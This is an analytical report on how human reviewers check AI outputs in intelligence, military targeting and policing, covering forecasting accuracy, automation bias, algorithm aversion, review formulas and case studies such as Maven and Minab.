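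The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, meaning that events they called likely happened even more often than their numbers implied. Agencies tend to train analysts against overconfidence instead. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Philip Tetlock (2018) worry that constant warnings about overconfidence will add needless uncertainty to assessments. Mandel and Barnes removed most of the underconfidence by adjusting the analysts' probabilities with a formula, so an analyst could judge which events are more likely than others and leave the exact figures to a machine.

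The 76% is hard to compare with other results, though, because the analysts chose what to forecast, some of the questions were easy, and no software was tested on the same ones.

Forecasting software is usually compared with superforecasters, people chosen by researchers for their exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The standard measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. In 2025, the best language model tested by the Forecasting Research Institute scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081, according to its *How well can large language models predict the future?*. Based on the trend, the institute expected the best language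 models to match superforecasters in late 2026.

AI systems likely matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, lists several systems whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, discards what is stale or irrelevant, and combines forecasts from several models. It therefore automates the first two of Parasuraman's stages almost completely. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets.

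Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected to the institute's comparison in *Not So Fast*. The human scores date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams and update often. The institute says its comparison relies on an extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment also thinks many of the questions are a poor match for what decision-makers ask, citing one about whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo.

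Another complaint is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on market questions, and one 2025 model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous writer, checked the scores of 527 forecasters in August and found that, after correcting for the number of tests, none had beaten the price they were given. The 527 included the superforecasters, so if failing to beat the market shows that Cassi's system is copying, it shows the same about them.

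Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, has fresher human scores, from a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, it had been about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on political questions, and now considers them close. (He works with an AI forecasting company.)

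On public questions that resolve within months, an agency should assume that good software is about as accurate as very good human forecasters and more accurate than most people. It is much less clear how software compares with people on questions that depend on secret reporting or won't resolve for years, since nobody has published that comparison.

### When review beats the tool alone

If a tool is good, a reviewer can easily make its results worse. Suppose it is right in 85% of cases. The analyst keeps a share *a* of its right answers and corrects a share *b* of its wrong ones, so the accuracy of the two together is:

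accuracy = 0.85a + 0.15b

If the analyst wrongly overrides one right answer in 20, *a* is 0.95 and the team scores 0.8075 + 0.15*b*. That is more than the tool's 0.85 only if *b*, the share of the tool's mistakes she corrects, is above about 0.28. In 2,000 cases, the tool gets 1,700 right and she changes 85 of those to wrong answers, so she has to correct more than 85 of its 300 mistakes for the team to do better than the tool alone.

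The bar rises quickly as the tool improves. For an analyst who spoils one right answer in 20:

| Tool's accuracy | Share of its mistakes she must correct |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 85% | 28% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 99% | Impossible |

In general, *b* divided by (1 − *a*) must exceed the odds that the tool is right. If the tool is right 85% of the time, those odds are 85 to 15, so the analyst must be at least 5.7 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one.

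The relevant measure here is the tool's accuracy on the cases the analyst sees. The airport software described earlier classified 99% of travellers correctly, but only 1% of its alerts were correct. A reviewer who sees only the alerts will almost certainly judge them more accurately than the software did.

An agency can find out whether review helps without knowing *a* and *b*. The team's answer differs from the tool's only where the analyst overrode it, so the agency can follow up the overrides and count how many fixed a mistake and how many created one. Working out how many mistakes she let through is much harder, because someone would have to check the cases she approved. This count of overrides treats all errors as equal, however. If a missed bomber is a hundred times worse than a needless search, one override that catches a bomber could justify dozens that lead to needless searches.

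Experiments give some idea of how often people meet the formula's condition. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the set-ups, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in most human-in-the-loop systems.

The teams beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the tool alone, whichever was better. The second comparison matters more for an agency that has both an analyst and a tool, because the agency could use the better of the two.

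The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, working together produced a gain of 0.46 over the people alone, but when the AI was better, it produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One experiment in the collection used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone.

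The formula implies that to raise accuracy on birds from 73% to 90%, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes, even if they never changed a right answer to a wrong one. With hotel reviews, they must have overridden at least one in 20 of the AI's right answers, and probably more. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. They found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, two remedies that designers often use.

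Most of the participants were not analysts; they included doctors, students and people paid for small online tasks. The results also varied greatly between experiments. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, when AI was much weaker. Their age probably makes the finding more worrying, because human review did harm on tasks where the AI outperformed people, and better models outperform people on more tasks.

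### Veto, deferral and averaging

In most of those experiments, the person made the final decision on every case. There are other ways to combine the person's judgement with the tool's, and the best one depends on what information the person has that the tool lacks.

With a veto, the analyst can only reject what the tool proposes, like the border analyst who could only dismiss alerts. In the airport example, the reviewers' veto spared about 9,000 innocent travellers but let ten more couriers through, which may be well worth it. An agency that adds a veto to catch more couriers has misunderstood it, because a veto cannot add anyone the tool missed.

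With deferral, each case goes to the tool or the analyst, depending on which is better at that kind of case. Suppose that the tool with 85% accuracy is right on 95% of 1,500 routine cases but only 55% of 500 unusual ones. If an analyst who is right 75% of the time takes over the unusual cases, the number of correct judgements rises from 1,700 to 1,800, or 90% of the total. She improves the result even though her accuracy is lower than the tool's overall accuracy, and she has four times as long for each case as she would reviewing all 2,000.

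Unusual cases are hard to identify, because a tool may assign high confidence to exactly the cases it gets wrong. Nobody checks the cases the tool keeps, so three quarters of the work has no human in the loop. There is very little evidence on how well deferral works in practice. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected divided the work in advance. On average, the human-machine teams in those three did better than the human or the tool alone, whichever was better, by 0.22 standard deviations, but with so few experiments the true effect could well be zero or negative.

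Averaging is for probabilities. The analyst says 70%, the tool says 55%, and the agency reports something in between. The surprising thing about it is that a worse forecaster can improve a better one. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, worked out when this happens. Call the existing forecast *g*, the language model's forecast *f*, and the outcome *y*. The combined forecast moves some fraction λ of the way from one to the other:

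combined = g + λ(f − g)

The best value of λ comes from past questions:

λ = − average of (f − g)(g − y) ÷ average of (f − g)²

The top line of the formula measures whether the existing forecast tends to be too high when the model's forecast is lower, and too low when the model's is higher. Suppose that on 100 past questions the market said 70%, the model said 55%, and the event happened 67 times. The market was 3 points too high and the model 12 points too low, so replacing the market with the model would be a mistake. But the model's forecast was still useful, because it differed from the market's in the right direction. The formula gives λ = 0.2, and the combined forecast is 67%. If the event had happened 70 times, λ would be zero and the agency should ignore the model, even if the model reported high confidence.

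Tiwari and colleagues combined existing forecasts on 4,974 questions with those of four fairly weak models that had no web access. The existing forecasts came mainly from markets and forecasting crowds. The best model's error was 25% higher than theirs, but combining them still cut the error by 3.35%. The models helped more where a market was thin or a crowd small, which is encouraging for intelligence agencies, where sometimes only two or three people follow a country.

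When the researchers showed a model the existing forecast before it made its own, the maximum gain from combining forecasts fell by about half. They tested models, not people, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, gives good reason to expect the same of an analyst who sees the tool's number before forming her own. The usual human-in-the-loop design shows the tool's answer first, though having the analyst write down her own probability beforehand would take very little effort.

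IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, had earlier paid for a large trial with human forecasters. Benjamin and colleagues (2023) describe a system in which 1,085 people forecast 398 real-world questions over eight months. Forecasts that combined people and statistical models were more accurate than those from a comparison group that had no machine forecasts. This shows that machine forecasts can help people, but not whether people's input made the machine forecasts more accurate.

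Pooling every forecast has drawbacks too. In Wilson's tournament, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, while the ten best bots were nearly level with them. Officers can't average a decision to stop a traveller with a decision not to, though they can average two scores and apply a threshold. Nobody has a sensible way to average two written assessments. Averaging also makes it less clear who is responsible, because the 67% in the example is neither the analyst's judgement nor the tool's.

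### How much to hand over

Intelligence officers disagree about how much to delegate to AI. Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), in *Emergent Intelligence*, argue for delegating much more. Grunspan is a retired CIA officer, and the other two work on digital strategy at the agency. They think the intelligence cycle is too slow for the amount of data and the speed of events, and they propose replacing it in three phases. In the first, AI processes data and officers verify the output. In the second, AI helps officers develop hypotheses. In the third, AI monitors the world and devises strategies, while people concentrate on oversight, ethics, leadership and final decisions.

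The last phase may not leave the final decisions with people. Grunspan and colleagues also write that AI "autonomously detects and exploits opportunities to influence adversarial behavior". On the scale above, exploiting an opportunity autonomously is level 7 or higher, in the stage where Parasuraman and colleagues were most cautious. Grunspan and colleagues may mean that officers would approve a strategy and leave its individual moves to software, but then a person would only be on the loop for the moves that make up an influence operation. They acknowledge that the plan depends on substantial advances in AI, and they offer no test of it.

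Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, also supports the case for speed. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, he warns that without change the US agencies could become obsolete before they realize it.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* (2026), written by the builders of a commercial intelligence system, also argues for abolishing the cycle, but for keeping judgement human. In their system, software collects and tags reports, and analysts decide how far to trust each source and how much each kind of event should count. The software then applies those weights to incoming information. It stores every judgement as the analyst made it, so that the team can later score it against events and trace a bad forecast to the weight that caused it.

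One argument for keeping people in charge is that a model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer, so nobody can hold it to account. That is a fair point about models, but psychologists have found since the 1970s that people often misreport the reasons for their own judgements too. A better argument for this design is that the stored weights actually produced the forecast, not that analysts know their own reasoning better than models do. Older work by Robyn Dawes and others also supports the design. They found that a formula using an expert's own weights often predicts better than the expert, because it applies them consistently.

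The design doesn't establish that the weights should come from an analyst. The Cipher Brief's contributors say that their system makes accuracy measurable but doesn't by itself make analysts more accurate, and that they have no long track record yet. If the scores eventually showed that a model set better weights, their argument from accountability would still stand, but keeping the analyst would mean losing some accuracy, and the agency would know roughly how much.

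Both camps would have software sort the raw reports, which may be the riskiest thing they agree on. Analysts learn which sources exaggerate, and what an ordinary week in a foreign army looks like, largely by reading reports that turn out not to matter. Analysts who join an agency after software takes over that reading will have fewer chances to learn this, and will be worse at recognising the unusual fact that should override a prediction. Parasuraman and colleagues listed loss of skill among the costs of automation in 2000. Agencies could limit this loss by having new analysts work some questions from the raw reports, without the software, and then compare their answers with the tool's.

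## When analysts trust a tool too much or too little

An analyst improves on a good tool only if she rejects its wrong answers far more often than its right ones. Analysts with automation bias accept a machine's output too readily, so they let too many wrong answers through. Algorithm aversion leads analysts to discount a machine's output even when it is more accurate than their own judgement, and they reject too many right answers as a result. An analyst can have both problems, sometimes with the same tool.

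### Wrong alerts and missing alerts

Suppose software that searches harbour photographs for warships marks a ferry, and the analyst reports it as a warship. Psychologists call this an error of commission, because she acted on a wrong output. If the software overlooks a submarine beside a pier in the next photograph, and she moves on because nothing is marked, she makes an error of omission.

Errors of commission can be fatal. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame the accidents partly on faults in the batteries' automated tracking and identification, and partly on an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

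Errors of omission are harder to find afterwards. An agency that audits the alerts its analysts approved will find the ferry but miss the submarine, which never produced an alert. To find such errors, someone would have to check a random sample of the photographs in which the software marked nothing.

People also miss rare things when they search without software. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures in a laboratory version of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. An analyst who carefully checks every photograph for submarines will therefore still miss some.

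### Why people stop checking

People check a tool less when it has a good track record. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varied. Checking less is partly a sensible use of time. If a tool is right 99 times in 100 and each output takes five minutes to check, an analyst who checks everything spends more than eight hours, on average, for each mistake she finds. That may well be worthwhile before an arrest, but few supervisors would approve it for routine work.

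A heavier workload also makes people more likely to miss a tool's failures. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues had volunteers use a flight simulator in which an automated system monitored the engines. Volunteers who only had to supervise that system caught nearly all its failures, but those who also had to steer and manage fuel missed many, especially if the system had been consistently reliable until then.

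Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on a task like an analyst's, with 9,016 adults in nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After answering, they usually saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as having had "extensive testing and training" and others as still being tested, and they chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

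Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. With AI advice, they switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the switching rate by 1.7 points. The predicted chance of switching was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a little, and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI are impressed by it but don't yet know enough to see its limits.

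This experiment mainly measured how often people switched answers, and switching to a right answer is not a mistake. Most participants also had little reason to defend their first answer, because they got about 53% of the practice rounds right and guessing would have got them 50%.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. When the AI was wrong in an easy round, cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and experience with AI. Cadets learn about AI in their training, which may be why they did better. But the civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, so training isn't the only possible explanation.

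The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of good judgement, and outside the laboratory it usually would be. In the experiment, though, the "extensively tested" advisers were wrong just as often as the others. Paying attention to a supplier's claims about testing protects users well only if the claims are true.

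Language models can sound confident about anything and usually give reasons. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who read a model's answers overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers, although answers with longer explanations were no more accurate.

In another 2025 experiment, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested what happens when people act on such answers. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, they put errors into the advice on three of the cases. The doctors who received the flawed advice scored about 73%, and those with error-free advice scored about 85%. All 44 had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. The experiment was small, and the doctors were not analysts, but reading a case file and judging between explanations is closer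 to intelligence work than identifying aircraft is.

### Discounting good advice

In 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correct information about the aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken picture of it. Kahn and colleagues use the case to argue that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias.

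The best-known evidence about security professionals comes from *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019). The researchers recruited 70 people who worked in US national security, mostly government employees and contractors, and 301 members of the public. Everyone estimated a man's weight from a photograph and forecast three events, such as whether Britain would formally begin to leave the EU by July 2017. They could then revise their answers after seeing advice. Everyone saw the same advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

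The measure was how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who starts at 40%, sees advice of 60% and settles on 45% has moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, giving it a weight of 25%. If the advice comes from one other person who is about as good as you are, the best weight is generally 50%. People in earlier studies gave advice an average weight of only 30% to 35%.

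Members of the public gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave it less than 30% weight whether it was labelled as human or algorithmic. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice was labelled as human, but the public's were more accurate when it was labelled as algorithmic, because the professionals had ignored most of the advice.

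The professionals discounted people's advice too, so they seem to have trusted themselves too much rather than algorithms too little, and "algorithm aversion" is not quite the right name for this. Their loss of accuracy was also measured on only three forecasts, and the advice on one of them was poor. It gave a 12% chance that a North American or EU country would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016, and this happened on 29 December. With more questions like that one, discounting the advice could have appeared to make the professionals more accurate.

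Kahn and colleagues also report that aversion was much more common than automation bias. In the easy rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and rejected right advice 44.4% of the time. The civilians' figures were 9.0% and 45.1%.

The figures for rejected advice are probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked for rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and they report 516. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, should produce only about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind. They seem to have counted nearly all of these rounds, including those in which the AI's answer matched the cadet's. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as averse to algorithms.

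The result changes after a rough correction for rounds in which the cadets already agreed with the AI. The AI's advice would have been right in about 258 of the 516 rounds. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, so they probably agreed with the AI from the start in about 199 of those 258. That leaves about 59 rounds in which they disagreed with the AI and it was right. They switched to its answer in 29 of these, or about half. When the AI was wrong and they were right, they switched only about 10% of the time. On these estimates, the cadets were fairly good at telling right advice from wrong.

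Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make errors became less willing to use it, even when it had done better than the human alternative. After a few weeks, the airport analyst described earlier, whose alerts were nearly all false, might trust them too little and dismiss them all with barely a glance. She might also trust the software too much by assuming that the travellers it hadn't flagged were safe.

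### What intelligence workers say

Experiments last a few minutes, but an analyst may use a tool for years. In *Trustable AI*, Dorton and Harper collected stories from people in naval intelligence about times they had gained or lost trust in a tool.

In one story, an aircraft carrier was training off Virginia when a junior sailor, whose supervisor was out of the room, reported a dangerous aircraft to the officer in charge of the ship's defence. The officer nearly called the crew to battle stations before realising that the threat could not be there. The sailor didn't know that the software was set to label every contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. The officer stopped trusting the sailor, the supervisor and their whole section, and they took nearly half the deployment to win that trust back.

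Being able to understand the tool mattered in eight of the nine stories, including all five about losing trust. A signals intelligence collector had learned that one tool was good at flagging things worth a look but bad at identifying them, and used it only for flagging. Trusting a tool only for the tasks it does well is probably the best outcome an agency can hope for.

The full study, *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (Dorton and Harper, 2022), came out the following year and again found that explainability and performance mattered most. In *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Dorton (2022) re-examined the study's 30 incidents and found that people's trust in a tool often depended on what other people did with it. Some analysts distrusted a model because they knew who had labelled its training data. In one project, the labellers had to choose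 a label for every item because they couldn't answer "I don't know".

Two people lost trust because their colleagues depended on the tool so much that they could no longer tell when it was wrong. One said of the specialists that "they aren't able to pick out errors". Another described a tool that gave its answer at once, while the analysts needed a month or longer to find the real figure. By then, officials had already accepted the tool's number, and their staff had to tell them it was wrong. In that office, the automation bias was among the officials who used the analysis, and the analysts could not have prevented it by being more careful.

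Trust can also fall because a tool is tiresome to use. MITRE (2024), a US research organisation, quotes a user from the same interviews who used a tool less because searching its reports for anything relevant took hours a day.

These interviews are good evidence of what analysts notice, but they don't show whether the analysts were right to trust the tools. The analysts also chose which incidents to describe, and one who had wrongly trusted a tool for years without finding out would have had no incident to report.

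### Which remedies reduce wrong acceptance

One remedy is to have the analyst record her own judgement before she sees the tool's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this online in 2021 with 199 people, along with two similar designs, one that made people wait for the AI's advice and one that made them ask for it. Taken together, the three designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did, though they didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

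Asking people to judge a case before they see a tool's advice may also make them reject good advice. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who had to write down a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Writing down an answer seems to have made them more attached to it.

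This trade gets worse as the tool gets more accurate, according to the accuracy formula in the previous section. But recording the analyst's first answer also lets the agency see every case in which the tool changed the analyst's mind, and learn from later events whether the change was for the better.

Participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues and by Kahn and colleagues all answered before they saw any advice. Analysts who see the tool's output first may well follow wrong advice more often than the cadets did.

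Analysts ask for explanations more than any other remedy, but explanations have a mixed record. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) tested them on US imagery analysts, 47 of whom finished the experiment. The analysts counted four-door cars in blurry satellite photographs with help from what they believed was an AI. Half of the original group saw only the AI's estimate. The others saw estimates from six models, with statistics on how well each fitted the data, and learned how to pick the best model. The estimates were actually random numbers centred on the true count, so an analyst who copied them would often have been wrong.

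Analysts with the fuller output were off by 3.94 cars on average, and the others by 6.06. But the two groups' answers were about equally close to the AI's estimates, so the explanation didn't measurably change how much they relied on the AI. Hood also found no significant difference in engagement, which leaves the improvement hard to explain. In a second experiment, editors and business analysts looked for errors in a text. They did better if they could choose between the short and full formats, whichever they chose.

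Explanations from language models can make overreliance worse. Sunnie Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that an explanation made people rely more on a model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers if they made the answers much easier to check. A paragraph on why a traveller resembles a smuggler probably won't help the border analyst, but a link to the two booking records that the software merged would let her find the mistake in seconds.

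Showing analysts a tool's confidence works best if that confidence is accurate. Steyvers and colleagues found that when they reworded a model's explanations to match the model's confidence, readers became better at judging which answers to believe. In a 2024 experiment with medical questions, Kim and colleagues had a model begin some answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but". People agreed with those answers less often and got more questions right overall, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers.

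But if a tool gives a wrong judgment about a decoy a high confidence rating, the analyst will be confident in it too. PNNL (2025), a US government laboratory, noted that it was still unclear how analysts use a model's statements of uncertainty, and planned to interview some of them. The format of these statements may also matter. In another of Hood's experiments, people led to feel like beginners accepted more recommendations if the tool switched between words and percentages after the practice rounds.

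Planted test errors measure the problem as well as reducing it. Airports have long inserted fake images of weapons into screeners' X-rays and told the screeners afterwards whether they caught them. An intelligence agency could do the same with wrong outputs. If it planted 50 false detections among 5,000 from the tool itself in a month, and analysts rejected 35 of the planted ones, they would be catching about 70% of such errors, give or take 13 percentage points. An agency can't get this figure by following up overrides alone.

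In a follow-up to Wolfe's experiment, short bursts of pictures with many targets, along with feedback, made people miss fewer rare targets later but raise more false alarms. Planted errors also take up reviewers' time, and someone has to make sure that none leads to a real arrest or strike. They must resemble the tool's real mistakes, or analysts will learn to spot only the planted ones. There is little published evidence on how well planted errors work for analysts who review AI output.

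Agencies therefore have to choose among these remedies based on experiments with doctors, vets and online volunteers. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies of AI tools, many of which gather and analyse public information. It recommends that analysts keep responsibility for verifying what the software finds, but reports that evaluation by human analysts is largely missing from the research and that verification is among the least studied stages of the work. Researchers in this field often propose human oversight but have rarely tested whether it catches the software's errors.

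### A target every 86 seconds

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 put this kind of review under extreme time pressure. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and helps identify targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the system helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one every 200 seconds over the month.

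Reviewers may have had more than 86 seconds for each target, because many teams can work at once and armed forces prepare target lists long before a war. The US military has not published the number of people checking, which is the important figure.

According to Kahn and colleagues, a US Army corps in the 2020s used Maven in an earlier exercise to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If each person worked a 12-hour shift and each target needed one reviewer, a staff of 2,000 handling 1,000 targets a day would have 24 hours of reviewer time per target. A staff of 20 would have about 14 minutes, with no breaks.

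Fourteen minutes may be enough to confirm that a missile launcher hasn't moved since yesterday, but it is probably not enough to find out who uses a building. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as intended, and that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. Militaries mainly use such systems to produce as many valuable targets as possible, according to Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, but the systems don't assess whether more strikes bring victory.

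Analysts at their desks face a milder version of the same pressure. In *Judgment Under tempo*, Edmondson, a senior US naval intelligence analyst, argues that digital platforms reward work that is fast and easy to read, which gradually makes it harder to reach a deeper understanding or hold back from a conclusion. He thinks the damage rarely shows up as an immediate error. If he is right, an agency that counts mistakes week by week will notice the problem late.

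### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) puts the death toll at 123 schoolchildren, while a UN mission reported 157 deaths. *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children* (Zhang, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed evidence of US responsibility as "AI". Internal Pentagon investigations, however, reportedly acknowledge that the US was responsible.

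The main allegation is that US forces relied on old information. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) says the site had changed but nobody had adequately updated the military's record of it. IBTimes UK says an unreleased Pentagon review blamed this outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

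*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

Nobody has established publicly what the person who approved the strike saw, how long that person had, or whether a recent photograph was available. Without those facts, no one can tell whether automation bias played a part. If the reviewer had a photograph of a playground and approved the target anyway because Maven recommended it, that would be a clear case of automation bias. If the rules told reviewers to accept such recommendations unless something looked wrong, the fault would lie mainly with whoever wrote the rules. Kahn and colleagues also draw this distinction.

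Early accounts of AI in war can also be wrong. Some reports on Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected militants in Gaza, suggested that officers had only seconds to review each target. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept.

It is also possible that the reviewer carefully checked the target against military records that were wrong. People made a similar mistake without any AI in 1999, when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, and its databases did not show where the embassy had moved. Several people reviewed that target, but they checked it against the same outdated information.

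The remedies above would have helped little in Belgrade, where the reviewers needed a source that didn't depend on the database, such as a diplomat who had visited the embassy. In Minab, a recent photograph might have been enough. If the reports about the Pentagon's review are accurate, the military had cut the staff most likely to ask for such a photograph.

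## How police review and override crime and risk predictions

Police departments have sometimes let researchers watch reviewers at work for months or years, which armed forces seldom do. Human review works differently in four European systems: burglary alerts in Germany and Switzerland, crime maps in the Netherlands, risk scores for victims of domestic violence in Spain, and risk scores for suspects in Durham.

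### Burglary alerts in Germany and Switzerland

PRECOBS (Pre Crime Observation System) uses burglars' habit of returning to places they know to forecast home burglaries. When a new burglary looks like professional work, the software raises an alert for the surrounding area. Egbert and Leese (2021), in *Criminal Futures*, describe three years of field research on how police departments handled such forecasts. Every department they studied kept a human in the loop. With PRECOBS, patrols received an alert only after a back-office operator approved it.

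The operator starts by rereading the data behind the alert. Her screen marks missing values in yellow, the facts that triggered the alert in blue, and any facts that count against it in magenta. One operator gave the example of a burglar who took only a PlayStation, which suggests a quarrel between former partners or a drug user who needed money, so another burglary nearby is unlikely. Another ruled out burglars who take bicycles from basements, because they aren't the professionals the software is meant to find. These overrides meet Meehl's standard because each rests on a fact that the model leaves out and that clearly changes the forecast.

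Some departments approved about half of their alerts and others up to 80%. This doesn't show which departments judged their alerts better, because the software may have produced worse alerts in places with patchier burglary reports.

Managers told operators that they were free to reject alerts, but several operators thought it safer to approve a doubtful one. An operator who rejects an alert may have to explain herself if a burglary follows. A bad approval is harder to detect, because when a patrol finds a quiet street, nobody can tell whether it scared a burglar away. The official documentation also favored approval, since operators were supposed to reject an alert only when they knew something that clearly contradicted it.

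Operators also struggled to put their doubts into words. Some said they had rejected alerts on a "gut feeling", which is hard to defend against a calculation. One department therefore required operators to discuss every alert with a colleague before deciding. Another gave them a checklist covering whether the burglar had entered a living area or only a garage, whether anyone had seen the burglar, and whether police might already have made an arrest. These measures gave operators arguments they could use, but Egbert and Leese's interviews can't establish whether the decisions became more accurate.

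One operator had 20 active alerts at once, far more than the patrols could handle, and picked among them more or less at random. Others tightened the software's criteria so that fewer alerts appeared, though only experienced operators dared to do this. Changing the settings is a less visible way to override the software, because it can suppress dozens of alerts without anyone rejecting any. An audit of rejected alerts would therefore miss it.

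### How Dutch intelligence officers replaced the forecast

Dutch police used the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) from 2015 to 2025. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, the system divided each police team's area into squares 125 metres wide and estimated the risk of a given type of crime in each square from recent incidents and the number of known suspects living nearby. Police managers decided where patrols went, but the managers at one station never really looked at the CAS map. They left that to intelligence officers, back-office staff who until then had mainly looked things up in police databases.

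Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva's *In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king* (2022) is based on 31 months of fieldwork with these officers. Waardenburg's dissertation, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021), contains a fuller version of the study, for which she spent 565 hours observing their work.

At first the intelligence officers passed on every prediction. To make the weekly overview, they selected a time slot from a menu 168 times and typed each prediction into a Word document. Managers found the lists too long and too vague to use.

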